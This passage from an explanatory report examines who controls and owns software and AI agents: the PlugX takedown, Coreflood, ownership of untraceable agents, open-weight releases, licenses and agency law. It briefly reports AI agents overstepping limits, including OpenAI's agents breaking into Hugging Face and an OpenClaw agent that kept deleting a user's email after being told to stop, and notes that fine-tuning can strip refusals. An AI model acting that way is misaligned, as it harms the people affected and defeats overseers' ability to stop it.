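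PlugX encrypted its messages, but part of the key was in its code and the server supplied the rest. The malware had no reliable way to check whose server it was. Anyone who took over the address could therefore send the infected machines whatever commands they liked, as Aimé and Meslay warned. The parties had very different combinations of rights and abilities:

| Party | Rights over the infected computers | What it could do |
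|---|---|---|
| The computers' owners | Full title | Remove PlugX, if they knew about it |
| Mustang Panda | None | Send commands, until it no longer had the address |
| Sekoia, from September 2023 | None | Send commands, at some legal risk |
| Police with a court's permission | Permission for a specified search or removal | Send the delete command, with access to Sekoia's server |

The operator, Mustang Panda, was still breaking into European shipping companies in 2024, according to the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, a sworn statement by an FBI agent. But it had lost or given up one address, which orphaned every computer that depended on that address.

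### Why Sekoia did not act alone

Aimé and Meslay found two ways to remove PlugX. A single reply from the server could trigger the malware's built-in command to delete itself, but this left infected flash drives untouched. They could instead send their own cleaning program in six replies. This program would also clean a flash drive, but only one plugged in at the time, and it would move and delete files on the drive. They considered this "very intrusive".

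Sekoia did neither on its own authority. The Record reports that Sekoia's researchers worried about the legal trouble a mass clean-up could cause and left the decision to each country's police and cybersecurity agencies. *Court Authorizes U.S. Gov't to Kill Zombies* (2011), a note by the law firm ZwillGen, explains that in the United States, a private party that makes someone's computer run or stop a program without permission may be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Act can therefore apply to removing spyware from a stranger's computer as well as installing it.

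Under Sekoia's "sovereign disinfection" plan, a national authority would list the networks it was willing to clean. For three months, Sekoia's server would then answer any PlugX request from those networks with a removal command or the cleaning program. The lists were necessary because some people connect through another country, for instance by satellite, so an internet address does not always show where a computer is.

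### The Coreflood precedent

American authorities had faced the same problem in 2011. The Coreflood botnet had run for nearly a decade and infected more than two million computers. On 12 April, the government seized five of the botnet's command servers and obtained a warrant for 29 internet domains. It also sued 13 unknown operators as "John Does", and a federal court in Connecticut allowed it to set up substitute servers. When an infected computer in the United States connected to a substitute server, the server sent a command for Coreflood to stop.

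The stop was temporary, because Coreflood tried to run again each time a computer restarted. The computers' owners could opt out if they wanted to keep Coreflood running, and the government would uninstall it only for identified victims who consented in writing. The operators never appeared in court to object.

The U.S. *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) reports that by 22 April, calls from American computers had fallen by nearly 90 percent. In one hospital network, Coreflood had infected about 2,000 of 14,000 computers, and the stop command gave staff time to repair them without losing more data.

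But calls from abroad, where the government sent no stop commands, also fell by more than 75 percent. Coreflood could no longer update itself anywhere, so antivirus companies had time to learn to recognize its latest versions. That probably explains much of the fall in the United States and abroad. Taking the servers away from the operators may have done more good than ordering the malware to stop.

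In a later action against the Bugat botnet, also called Dridex, the Justice Department cited Coreflood as a precedent for using substitute servers.

### One judge for computers in every district

The Justice Department preferred to use search warrants for some botnets, but a federal magistrate judge could generally issue a warrant only for property in their own district. In *Ensuring Botnets Are Not "Too Big to Investigate"*, the department argued that investigators might have to file the same application in all 94 federal districts at once, which was practically impossible.

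Since 1 December 2016, an amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has allowed one judge to authorize remote searches and seizures on computers across the country if hackers have damaged computers in at least five districts. Coppage notes in *The New Rule 41* that the amendment also covers computers whose users have hidden their location.

The civil liberties group CDT (2016) objected that the amendment would let the government search many innocent people's computers under one warrant. CDT thought such mass remote searches would violate the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires a warrant to describe the place the police will search. It also feared that agents would search computers abroad without going through the usual treaties. The Justice Department replied that judges would apply the same constitutional standards as before, and that the rule only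 settled which judge to ask.

### How the police removed PlugX

The French police got access to Sekoia's server, and the Paris prosecutor's office supervised an international clean-up in 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of infected networks, 22 showed interest in removing the malware, and ten went ahead. The server sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 addresses, mostly using the simple delete command. The average was nearly eleven messages per address, perhaps because several infected computers shared an address or because flash drives reinfected some of them.

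The FBI had counted at least 45,000 U.S. IP addresses contacting the server since September 2023. It obtained its first removal warrant under the amended Rule 41 on 28 August 2024 and eight more after that, because each lasted only 14 days. The FBI tested the delete command and found it did not affect legitimate files. The affidavit described the computers by their behavior, as U.S. machines that contacted the PlugX server and responded to a request for their IP address. The warrant did not allow the FBI to copy people's files.

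In January 2025, the Justice Department announced that the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. Because computers' addresses change, the count of 45,000 addresses can't be used to work out what share of the infected computers the FBI cleaned. In December the FBI still believed that numerous machines were infected. Commands from the server could not reach computers that were offline or flash drives that were unplugged.

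The FBI did not ask the owners for consent. It planned to notify them afterwards through their internet providers, since early publicity might let the hackers change the malware. That reason was fairly weak by then, because Sekoia's researchers had described their takeover at a public conference in April 2024. The government went further than it had with Coreflood, when it needed written consent to delete the malware.

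The case partly answers CDT's objection, since the warrant was narrow and left other countries to decide for themselves. Still, a faulty command would have reached thousands of innocent people's computers, and most of those people would not have known whom to blame.

The warrants allowed the FBI to delete the malware, but it could do so only because Sekoia had bought the IP address for $7 and the malware's authors had written a delete command. The first American warrant came more than eleven months after the purchase. The delay did little visible harm, because Mustang Panda could not use the address while Sekoia held it. A court could not safely have waited that long to act against an agent that was choosing its own targets.

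Authorities now use these powers fairly often. In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets that had hijacked more than three million devices, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They seized servers and domains, which cuts devices off from their operators but doesn't by itself remove the malware. In November the FBI and its partners went further against Gootloader, a program criminals used in ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims. *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026) reports that they removed it from more than 100 servers.

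### Who owns an agent whose operator has vanished

Nobody needed to decide who owned PlugX before deleting it. Ownership matters more for an AI agent that earns money or does useful work, because someone may want to keep it running, and someone has to pay its taxes and answer for its mistakes.

Fagan's answer depends on whether anyone can trace the agent. In his main example, a company called Parent builds an AI to look for gaps between existing patents and tells it to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, the AI sets up its own business selling medical software based on what it has found. Fagan would give that business to Parent under the doctrine of accession, by which a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. He argues that a company would invest less in building an AI if it expected to lose whatever the AI produced.

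Accession has a practical advantage, because tracing an agent to its owner may also lead to the person who can stop it. Once OpenAI knew that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own, it could shut them down. But identifying an owner who has vanished may not help. If the operator has died, title passes to heirs who may not know the password, or even that the agent exists.

An agent may also be untraceable because its owner lost track of it, another agent created it, or someone designed it to be untraceable. If it is on a private server, Fagan would usually award ownership to whoever has exclusive use of that server. If it is on a large cloud service, he would apply the rule of first possession and award ownership to the first person to gain "decrypted access" and take custody of it. This test is fairly easy to apply and quickly puts the agent under someone's control. He would not award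 ownership to the cloud company, which did nothing to attract the agent and has no special reason to improve it.

Governments or charities could pay a bounty for capturing agents that are worth less than the cost of capture. Fagan sees no point in making the government the default owner, since it would have no control until somebody captured the agent, and its claim might discourage others from trying.

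### Escaped animals and lost property

Under the old rule of first possession, a wild animal belongs to whoever first takes possession of it. In the New York case *Pierson v. Post* (1805), one man was chasing a fox when another killed it and carried it off. The court gave the fox to the second man because pursuit alone was not possession. Fagan suggests that close pursuit might be enough for an AI agent, which would protect someone who had spent months breaking its encryption. But the majority in *Pierson* wanted a rule that would prevent disputes over who had been chasing an animal, and a clear test of whether someone has gained access to an agent is attractive for the same reason.

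A captured wild animal can also become ownerless again. In *Mullett v. Bradley* (1898), another New York court held that the owner of an escaped sea lion lost title to it once it regained its natural freedom. This is the closest support in the common law for the idea that an owner who loses control can also lose title. Fagan thinks an agent that takes a long time to recover would probably return to the commons in the same way.

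A Colorado court reached a different result in *Stephens v. Albers* (1927). A silver fox had escaped from a fur farm, and a rancher shot it. The court held that the farm still owned the pelt, partly because tattoos in the fox's ears showed it had come from a breeder. An AI developer could similarly put an identifying mark in an agent's code. The mark would help preserve the developer's title to the agent, though it would not help the developer catch it.

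Tame animals and ordinary goods follow a different rule. A farmer whose cow wanders off still owns it. Someone who finds a lost ring has a better claim to it than almost anyone else, but the person who lost it normally has a stronger one. Owners lose their property by abandonment only if they intend to give it up, and losing control of it does not prove that intention. The insurers of the *Central America* kept their claim to its gold for the same reason.

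An AI agent seems more like the cow than the sea lion, because people made it and it has no natural freedom to return to. If courts took this view, whoever captured a lost agent might have to give it back when its owner turned up, which would weaken the incentive Fagan wants to create. A legislature could fix this by ending the old owner's claim after a set period, as many laws on lost property already do.

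### Title as a prize for control

The court in *Van Loon* reasoned that a thing nobody can control has no owner. Under the rule of first possession, whoever gains control of an ownerless thing becomes its owner. Under Fagan's test, the first taker must decrypt the agent and take custody of it before acquiring title, so title cannot be what gives the taker control.

Defenders of ownership can reasonably reply that someone may do the difficult work of getting control if it could earn them title, just as salvage crews go to sunken ships in the hope of a reward. This could well happen with a profitable agent.

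A harmful agent is worth little or nothing to its captor, so everything depends on the bounty. Suppose that a hunter spends c on the attempt and has a probability p of succeeding. Success brings an agent worth V and a bounty B, along with liabilities of ℓ. The attempt is worthwhile on average if

B > c/p + ℓ − V

For example, an attempt might cost $100,000 and have a one-in-four chance of success. If the agent is worthless and comes with $50,000 of liabilities, the bounty must exceed $450,000. If ten equally good hunters compete and only one can win, each has at most a one-in-ten chance, and the bounty must exceed $1.05 million. Fagan accepts that such races waste effort and supports a bounty only when the benefit of capture exceeds its cost.

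For PlugX, c was little more than $7 and some researchers' time. Sekoia took over the address without a bounty, and a bounty would not have given it permission to delete anything. In such cases, legal protection for people who follow an approved procedure would help more than money. Fagan notes that lawmakers could change the hacking laws to allow the capture of untraceable AI. They would have to draft the change carefully, because criminal hackers could also claim to be chasing an ownerless agent.

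First possession has two further difficulties when the thing is software:

- An agent can exist in many copies. The person who catches a fox has the only one, but someone who decrypts an agent on one server has not captured its copies elsewhere. Several hunters could each be the first taker of a different copy.
- Good encryption may be impossible to break. Fagan treats decryption as a matter of skill and computing power, but no realistic amount of either will recover a well-made key. If the only key is inside a secure enclave, there may never be a first taker.

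Legal title can also achieve little under Fagan's rule for private machines. If nobody had traced PlugX, the rule could have made tens of thousands of people the owners of the copies of this spying program on their computers, without their knowledge. They already had the right to remove PlugX, so owning it would have changed nothing until someone told them it was there.

### Walking away from a harmful agent

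If losing or giving up an agent ended its owner's responsibility, owners would have a reason to abandon dangerous ones. Tyler Cowen, whom Fagan quotes, similarly describes how someone could program an AI to work for them, renounce ownership, and keep enjoying its services tax-free. Fagan adds that an operator could pass off a secretly controlled agent as an independent contractor to avoid liability for accidents.

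The law limits how far people can escape duties by giving up property. In *Pocono Springs Civic Association v. MacKenzie* (1995), a Pennsylvania couple tried to abandon a vacant lot that they could neither build on nor sell. The court held that they still owned it and still owed the local association its fees. Keepers of dangerous animals can likewise remain liable for harm the animals cause after escaping. A legislature could apply the same principle to AI by letting operators give up the benefits of owning an agent but not the duties they took on when they released it.

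Such a rule works only if someone can find the operator. When the operator can't be traced, Fagan would find a new owner who can pay the taxes and bear the liability. But those burdens make capture less attractive, especially if the agent has done a lot of damage. It would be better to make the new owner responsible only for what happens after capture and to leave liability for earlier harm with whoever released the agent, even if nobody ever finds that person. Victims might then go uncompensated, which is a real drawback, but someone would have a reason to take the agent over.

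A bounty can also create a bad incentive, because the person best placed to capture an agent is the one who released it and kept the key. An anonymous operator could let an agent do some damage, have an associate pretend to find it, and collect the reward.

Most AI agents whose operators vanish will probably stop on their own, because somebody has to pay for their computing. When the operator's credit card expires, the cloud company closes the account, or the developer of a hosted model cuts off access. PlugX kept running because it needed very little computing power and its victims supplied the electricity. An AI agent could do this only if it ran on other people's machines and had its own copy of a model's weights.

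## Open-weight releases: control after anyone can copy the model

An AI agent with its own copy of a model's weights would not need any developer to keep the model available. Such copies are easy to get because many developers publish their weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) uses "open weights" for models that anyone can download and run, and "open source" for those whose developers also provide the training data and code. A developer that publishes a model still controls the copies on its own machines but loses reach over all other running copies. Reach over running copies is one of the five conditions of operational control.

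### What a developer publishes

An open-weight release is a set of files. The largest contain the weights, and smaller ones describe how the model's layers fit together and how it divides text into tokens. Users load the files into ordinary software, which turns text into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer by layer, to produce the next token. This all runs on the user's machine, so the copy works without an internet connection. The developer has no list of who is running the model and no way to update or stop the copies remotely. Anthropic was in a similar position with Claude on isolated government networks, but it knew who had the copies.

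Users can also change a published model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a small set of new examples. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests in much the same way, by adjusting its weights, so further training can weaken or erase those refusals at a tiny fraction of the original cost. A separate filter is even easier to get rid of, because the user can choose not to run it. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, report that nothing reliably prevents harmful changes to published weights, though researchers are trying to make such changes more expensive.

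The best open-weight models are now a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them on an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which a closed model had reached 177 days earlier. These figures exclude unreleased models, so the gap with the strongest models inside the labs is probably larger.

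Kimi's weights came out 64 days after a closed model first reached the same score. If the closed model's developer had found a dangerous ability a month after release, it could have withdrawn the model, but an open-weight model of similar general strength would have appeared about five weeks later. A similar score does not guarantee the same dangerous ability.

### Hosted, leaked and released models

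The developer of a hosted model can cut off all users at once, as Anthropic did in June. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the company could not verify each user's nationality in real time. If the weights had been public, cutting off access would have stopped only Anthropic's own service.

A hosted service also lets a developer act against one user. Henderson and Lemley give the example of OpenAI banning the account of a political group that had used its model to build a "clone" of the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. A ban works only if people need an account to use the model.

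A leak differs legally from a release because the developer never gave permission, but it has almost the same effect on operational control. In February 2023, Meta announced a model called LLaMA and began giving the weights to approved researchers for noncommercial use. About a week later, someone posted the weights as a torrent, a file that downloaders also share with each other, so Meta had no single server to shut down. Henderson and Lemley describe how Meta sent takedown requests to websites with unofficial copies but gave up as the model spread and people contested the requests. That July, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

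The lack of permission still gave a company with investors and lawyers good reason not to build a product on a leaked model, even if it had the files, but it gave no such reason to someone planning a crime.

### What the developer still owns

Weights are the largest single investment in a modern model, as The Leaflet's *The heart of AI is not the code, it is the weights* points out, but their legal protection is uncertain. Copyright would help a developer most, because it binds strangers who have never agreed to anything. Henderson and Lemley think American law probably gives no copyright in weights, for two reasons:

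- Copyright requires a human author. A developer chooses the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the individual numbers.
- Copyright does not cover a procedure, system or method of operation, and weights seem to be purely functional.

The best counterargument is that courts protect object code, the 1s and 0s a computer runs, even though hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something programmers wrote, whereas weights, which training produces, are not. Their view seems more likely to prevail, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that there is still no settled precedent.

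European law has an additional right that protects databases. Sousa e Silva (2024), in *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, considers whether it could cover weights. The right rewards investment in obtaining, checking or presenting data, and does not require creativity. But in 2004 the EU's Court of Justice held that investment in creating data does not count, and a developer arguably creates its weights.

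Other people may have stronger copyright claims over a copy of a model than its developer. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* reports that on 31 July 2026 a Munich court treated songs memorized by models on German servers as infringing copies. A British court had taken the opposite view of weights in a case against Stability AI, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. If the German view prevails, a music collecting society might be able to make a German host remove an open-weight model when the model's developer could not.

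Trade secret law protects weights only while they are secret, so publishing them ends that protection. The developer can still keep its training data and methods secret. If the weights leak, the developer may have a claim against whoever took them, but it will struggle to argue that they are still secret once thousands of people have them.

A developer keeps its trademark rights after releasing a model, but they protect only the model's name. The developer can object if someone sells an altered version as the original, but the seller can solve the problem by renaming it. Meta's Llama 3.1 license, by contrast, requires the name of any model built on Llama to begin with "Llama".

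### The argument that license terms are a mirage

Many developers try to keep some influence over a published model through its license. *Current Model Cards* found that 17.8 percent of the models it examined had customized licenses with rules on acceptable use, and another 3.4 percent belonged to Google's Gemma family, which has a separate policy. Such rules commonly forbid harmful uses such as fraud, impersonation and weapons work.

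Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that these rules do much. Their argument about open-weight licenses runs roughly as follows:

1. An open-source license gives permission to use copyrighted work on certain conditions. Users who break the conditions lose the permission and become infringers.
2. If nobody has copyright in the weights, users never needed that permission, so the threat of losing it is empty.
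3. The developer must then rely on contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it.
4. Open-weight licenses let users pass the model on, and the next person may never have agreed to anything.

Even a valid contract may fail in court, because federal copyright law can override a contract that tries to create something like copyright in material Congress left unprotected. American courts disagree about when this happens. The main anti-hacking law is little help either, since a user who removes a model's refusals already had lawful access to all its weights. Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislators should restrict harmful uses directly rather than rely on companies' terms.

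They allow that some terms may be useful. A court might well enforce a specific rule against someone who clearly accepted it, and a ban on impersonating people is more likely to be enforced than a ban on building a competing model. Terms can also work without a court, because companies prefer to avoid lawsuits and people often feel bound by contracts that the law would not enforce.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without disclosing it. The model's license requires some large commercial users to credit the model. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* reports that an independent developer discovered the connection within hours, and a Cursor co-founder admitted that the omission was a mistake. Moonshot called the arrangement "an authorized commercial partnership", so it is unclear whether Cursor broke the license. Public attention still produced an answer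 faster than a court would have, but it works mainly on companies that care about their reputation.

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) defends use restrictions as an option for developers and calls for better ways to check whether users follow them. According to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), licenses that restrict how AI models are used are kept in only 4.2 percent of the steps from a model to an application built on it. A programmer who finds such an application may see a permissive license and never learn that the model's original developer restricted its use.

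In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) approach the problem from the user's perspective and propose voiding some terms and penalizing companies that include many unenforceable ones. This would make licenses more honest, but developers would lose some of the influence they get from people who mistakenly believe the terms bind them.

Nobody has properly tested these arguments in court. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its rules on responsible use, and no court appears to have enforced a model license against a downstream user since. A ruling would affect compensation more than control. Even if developers won every point, they would have a claim against the user but would still need that user or the police to switch the copy off.

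### A dangerous ability found a month after release

Suppose that a developer publishes a model on 1 March. On 1 April it discovers that, after a little fine-tuning, the model can break into the control systems of water plants. Thousands of people already have the weights. The developer could try several things:

| Measure | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the model from its repository | New downloads from that page | Existing copies and mirrors |
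| End the license | Users who accepted it and choose to comply | Users with an irrevocable license, and anyone who ignores the notice |
| Send takedown notices | Mirrors on cooperative websites | Torrents and private computers |
| Ask cloud companies to drop the model | Copies those companies offer to customers | Copies on private hardware |
| Sue users | People it can identify, in countries where courts will act | Anonymous users, and harm done before a judgment |

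Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, remained easy to get after its original page was deleted. Runway, one of the companies behind the model, removed the page from Hugging Face in August 2024, according to a notice by the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai. Other users soon shared copies. ZXC172 offers an "archival re-upload" in *Stable Diffusion v1.5*. Another user, aki0327, complained that they couldn't see or accept the license because the page was gone, and received a link to a copy with the same content. In November 2025, Hugging Face listed 2.36 million downloads for that copy, though automated systems may account for many of them.

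A developer that discovers a danger in its model may not be able to end the license. The widely used Apache 2.0 license is irrevocable as long as the user keeps to its terms. Meta can terminate a Llama license if the user breaches it, and the user must then delete the model, but the discovery of a danger is not a breach. In the license for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the licensor reserved the right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise", but the files included no technical means of doing so.

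American takedown notices depend on copyright, so they have the weakness that Henderson and Lemley identified. If a user formally disputes a notice, the website can put the file back after 10 to 14 business days unless the developer sues. Websites can also remove a model voluntarily, but they may not know whose request to honor. In 2022 Stability AI, another company behind Stable Diffusion, asked Hugging Face to take down Runway's version 1.5, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* records that the platform did not know what agreement the two companies had and marked the model as disputed. Stability then withdrew its request.

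For very large models, cloud companies are a more promising target. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which take up 1.1 terabytes at one byte each, far more than an ordinary computer's memory. Most people who use a model that large will probably do so through a company that hosts it. If the few largest hosts agreed to drop the model, many users would lose access the same day. This would not stop a government or a well-funded criminal group with its own machines, and smaller models with similar abilities tend to come out later.

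Removing every copy of a released model is hard even if almost everyone cooperates. If n people have copies and each independently deletes theirs with probability p when asked, the chance that no copy survives is pⁿ. With 1,000 people and p = 0.99, that chance is about one in 23,000. On average ten copies would survive, and any of their holders could publish the model again.

Whether removing most copies of a model is worthwhile depends on the danger. It would help a good deal against fake nude images, because the harm grows with the number of users and many of them would not bother to look for another copy. It would do much less to protect water plants, because one capable attacker is enough to cause the harm.

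### How laws deal with copies the developer cannot reach

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, required developers to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown". Open-source developers objected that no one could do this for published weights. The final text limited the requirement to training and to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", so a company that had released a model would have had to stop only its own copies.

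Despite the carve-out, the rest of the bill applied to open-weight developers. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model, or a modified version of it, could cause mass casualties or comparable damage, and the bill would have barred release if the risk was unreasonable. The bill thus put the burden on the decision to publish, the last point at which the developer could control everyone's use of the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it focused on the size and cost of models rather than the risks of their use.

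The EU's AI Act has no such carve-out. Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model, including a powerful open-weight one, restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

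It is less clear what such a recall would involve. The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems, not for models. A withdrawal is a measure "aiming to prevent" further supply, and a recall is one "aiming to achieve" the system's return, or to take it out of service or disable it. Under this wording, a developer could probably comply by deleting its repository, contacting known mirrors and hosts, and asking users to delete their copies, even if some copies remained. Carmakers cannot force drivers to bring in a defective car either, but they can find most owners through registration records, while a developer usually has no comparable list.

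People who modify a model may also fall outside these duties. The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat them as providers of a new general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and removing a model's refusals takes far less than that.

American policy currently gives open-weight models more freedom before release, when review would be most useful. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August on a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the scheme covers closed American models with the strongest hacking abilities, which developers would submit before release, and that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities jump. If a review found a danger after release, the developer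 could still fix a hosted model for everyone, but with published weights the review could only help prevent the same danger in the next version.

The exemption has a reasonable defense. American open-weight models are about six months behind the best closed models, so tests of closed models should reveal most new dangers first. It is also unclear how much a stricter American rule would achieve on its own. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) wrote in October that more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one if not for two new American releases.

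### Users who control their own copies

Supporters of open-weight models regard the developer's loss of control as a benefit because users gain that control. Someone who runs a model on their own machine can stop it, alter it or keep an old version without asking a vendor. A sudden suspension like the one in June would not affect them. Hugging Face relied on this freedom when it used GLM-5.2 to finish its July investigation.

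Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives other examples, including a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language and a Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers. "They own it, and that is the whole idea," writes Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian. People who download somebody else's model own it in a looser sense. They may have no intellectual property in the weights, but they have a working copy that nobody can easily take away.

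Releasing a model's weights divides control among the people who run copies. Each of them can switch off their own copy, which nobody can do with an immutable smart contract, but nobody can switch off every copy. This can be an improvement when an accident happens, because the user does not have to wait for a vendor's help.

This arrangement works badly when the person in control is the one causing the harm. A fraudster running a modified model has the access, knowledge and time to shut it down, but does not want to. The victims have no control over that copy, and the original developer may not know it exists. Defenders of open release can answer that fraud is already a crime and that the police can seize the fraudster's computer if they can find it.

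## Agency law and liability: whether answering for a system brings control over it

Someone who loses money to a fraudster's modified model may never find the fraudster and may want the model's developer to pay instead. A court can sometimes order a person to pay for harm caused by an AI system even if that person could not have stopped it. Defenders of ownership cite this liability in support of their view, because an owner who expects to pay for accidents has a reason to keep the system under control. That incentive might come from agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, or from tort law, which determines who must compensate the victims of accidents and other wrongs.

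### Why an AI system is not a legal agent

American courts often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law. Under section 1.01, agency arises when one person, the principal, and another, the agent, both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control". Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that software never gives this consent. Software is also not a legal person. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when they malfunction in ways nobody expected.

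A person who agrees to be an agent takes on duties, and the law can penalize a breach. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a principal tells an agent to spend no more than $100 on sending a document overnight, and the agent spends $150. The agent may then owe the principal the extra $50. A model can produce the words "I agree", but it has no money to repay and no fear of a lawsuit, so the same rule would not restrain it.

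Agency law also presupposes that the principal has a right to control the agent, but it doesn't give the principal the ability to do so. A principal keeps the right even if they never use it or the agent is on another continent. Withdrawal of an agent's authority takes effect when the agent has notice of it. This usually works with people, because an agent who knows that the authority has ended has a good reason to stop. Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent, however, kept deleting her email even though she gave it notice several times.

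### Software limits and objective standards

Desai and Riedl (2026) disagree with legal scholars who want to treat AI agents much as the law treats human ones. Their paper, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, draws on agency law to identify problems, such as agents that exceed their authority or serve someone else's interests, and looks to software engineering for solutions.

Desai and Riedl's main solution is the application programming interface, or API, the set of requests one program will accept from another. An AI agent that books flights has to send its requests to the airline's server. If the server accepts no more than nine seats per booking, the agent can't buy a thousand, even if it misreads its instructions. They would also train models in loyalty, a duty they think computer science has neglected. For example, a shopping agent might find an item at $425 but buy it at $450 because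 the agent's supplier has a deal with the second seller. A human agent who did this would break the law. Desai and Riedl also want AI agents to explain their plans in time for users to step in.

An API limit is a form of operational control because it works whether or not the model follows its instructions. But whoever runs the server holds that control, and PocketOS's host had not required confirmation for deletions. An agent that runs commands on its owner's computer may not need an API, and an agent that is good at hacking can look for a way around the limit.

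Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that AI programs have no intentions. Because many legal rules depend on what somebody intended or knew, a company could escape some kinds of liability by replacing its employees with software. Ayres and Balkin would therefore judge an AI system's behavior by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done. They would hold the people and companies that design, deploy and use the system responsible, so that nobody owes less care by using a program instead of a person.

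A company may be hard to prosecute for hacking that its AI agents do without being told to. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that accounts of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But prosecutors under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act must show that the defendant gained access intentionally and knew the facts that made it unauthorized, and no one at OpenAI had told the agents to break in. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he would not look to that law for such a case.

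The two proposals are compatible. Objective standards would determine who pays after an accident, and limits in software might prevent the accident. Neither proposal requires AI systems to become legal persons.

### Quoine v B2C2: a sale at 250 times the market price

In a Singapore case, judges had to decide what a program's owner "knew" about trades that nobody had watched. The dispute was between Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2, a trading firm that used it. In April 2017, after a change of passwords, Quoine failed to update a program that imported prices from other exchanges. Orders to trade ether for bitcoin became scarce. Quoine's system then wrongly classified two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to cover their debts, and it automatically bought ether for them at whatever price was on offer.

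The offers came from B2C2. Maxime Boonen, who wrote most of B2C2's trading program, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate, for when the program detected too few other orders. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for more than 3,000 bitcoin.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The exchange's terms made completed trades irreversible, but Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake. Under the law of unilateral mistake, this depended on what the other side knew. The programs that made the trades had no knowledge, so in February 2020 a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked to Boonen's state of mind, mainly when he wrote the program. The majority asked whether he had realized that nobody would accept such a price except by mistake, and whether he had meant to take advantage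 of that. It found that he had done neither, so Quoine had broken its contract.

Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the error obvious. His approach resembles the objective standard that Ayres and Balkin later proposed.

The majority's test suits a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input. Boonen had chosen the number 10, so a court could ask why. If a language model negotiates a price, the programmer may have made no such choice. The trial judge had left open how the law should treat a program with "a mind of its own". The majority's test seems a poor rule for unpredictable systems, because the less a programmer thinks about what an agent might do, the harder it is to prove that the programmer knew anything.

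Quoine could undo the trades in practice but had no right to, the reverse of an owner locked out of its own system. Its customers had neither the ability nor the right to undo them. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every state has adopted, also allows two programs to make a contract even if no person knew about it. An owner may therefore have to honor a deal it had no chance to stop.

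### Negligence, employees, animals and products

If an AI system injures a stranger, there is usually no contract, so the victim has to rely on tort law. Tort law offers several grounds for holding someone liable, and the role of control differs among them.

| Ground | Who pays | What the victim must show | Role of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whoever was careless | Carelessness that caused the harm | A court asks what controls a reasonable person would have had |
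| Employer's liability | The employer | A wrong by an employee in the course of work | The employer must have a right to control how the employee works |
| Strict liability for animals | The owner or keeper | Harm by a wild animal, or by a tame one known to be unusually dangerous | Careful control is no defense |
| Product liability | The manufacturer, or sometimes an importer | A defect that caused the harm | In the EU, continuing control extends the manufacturer's liability |

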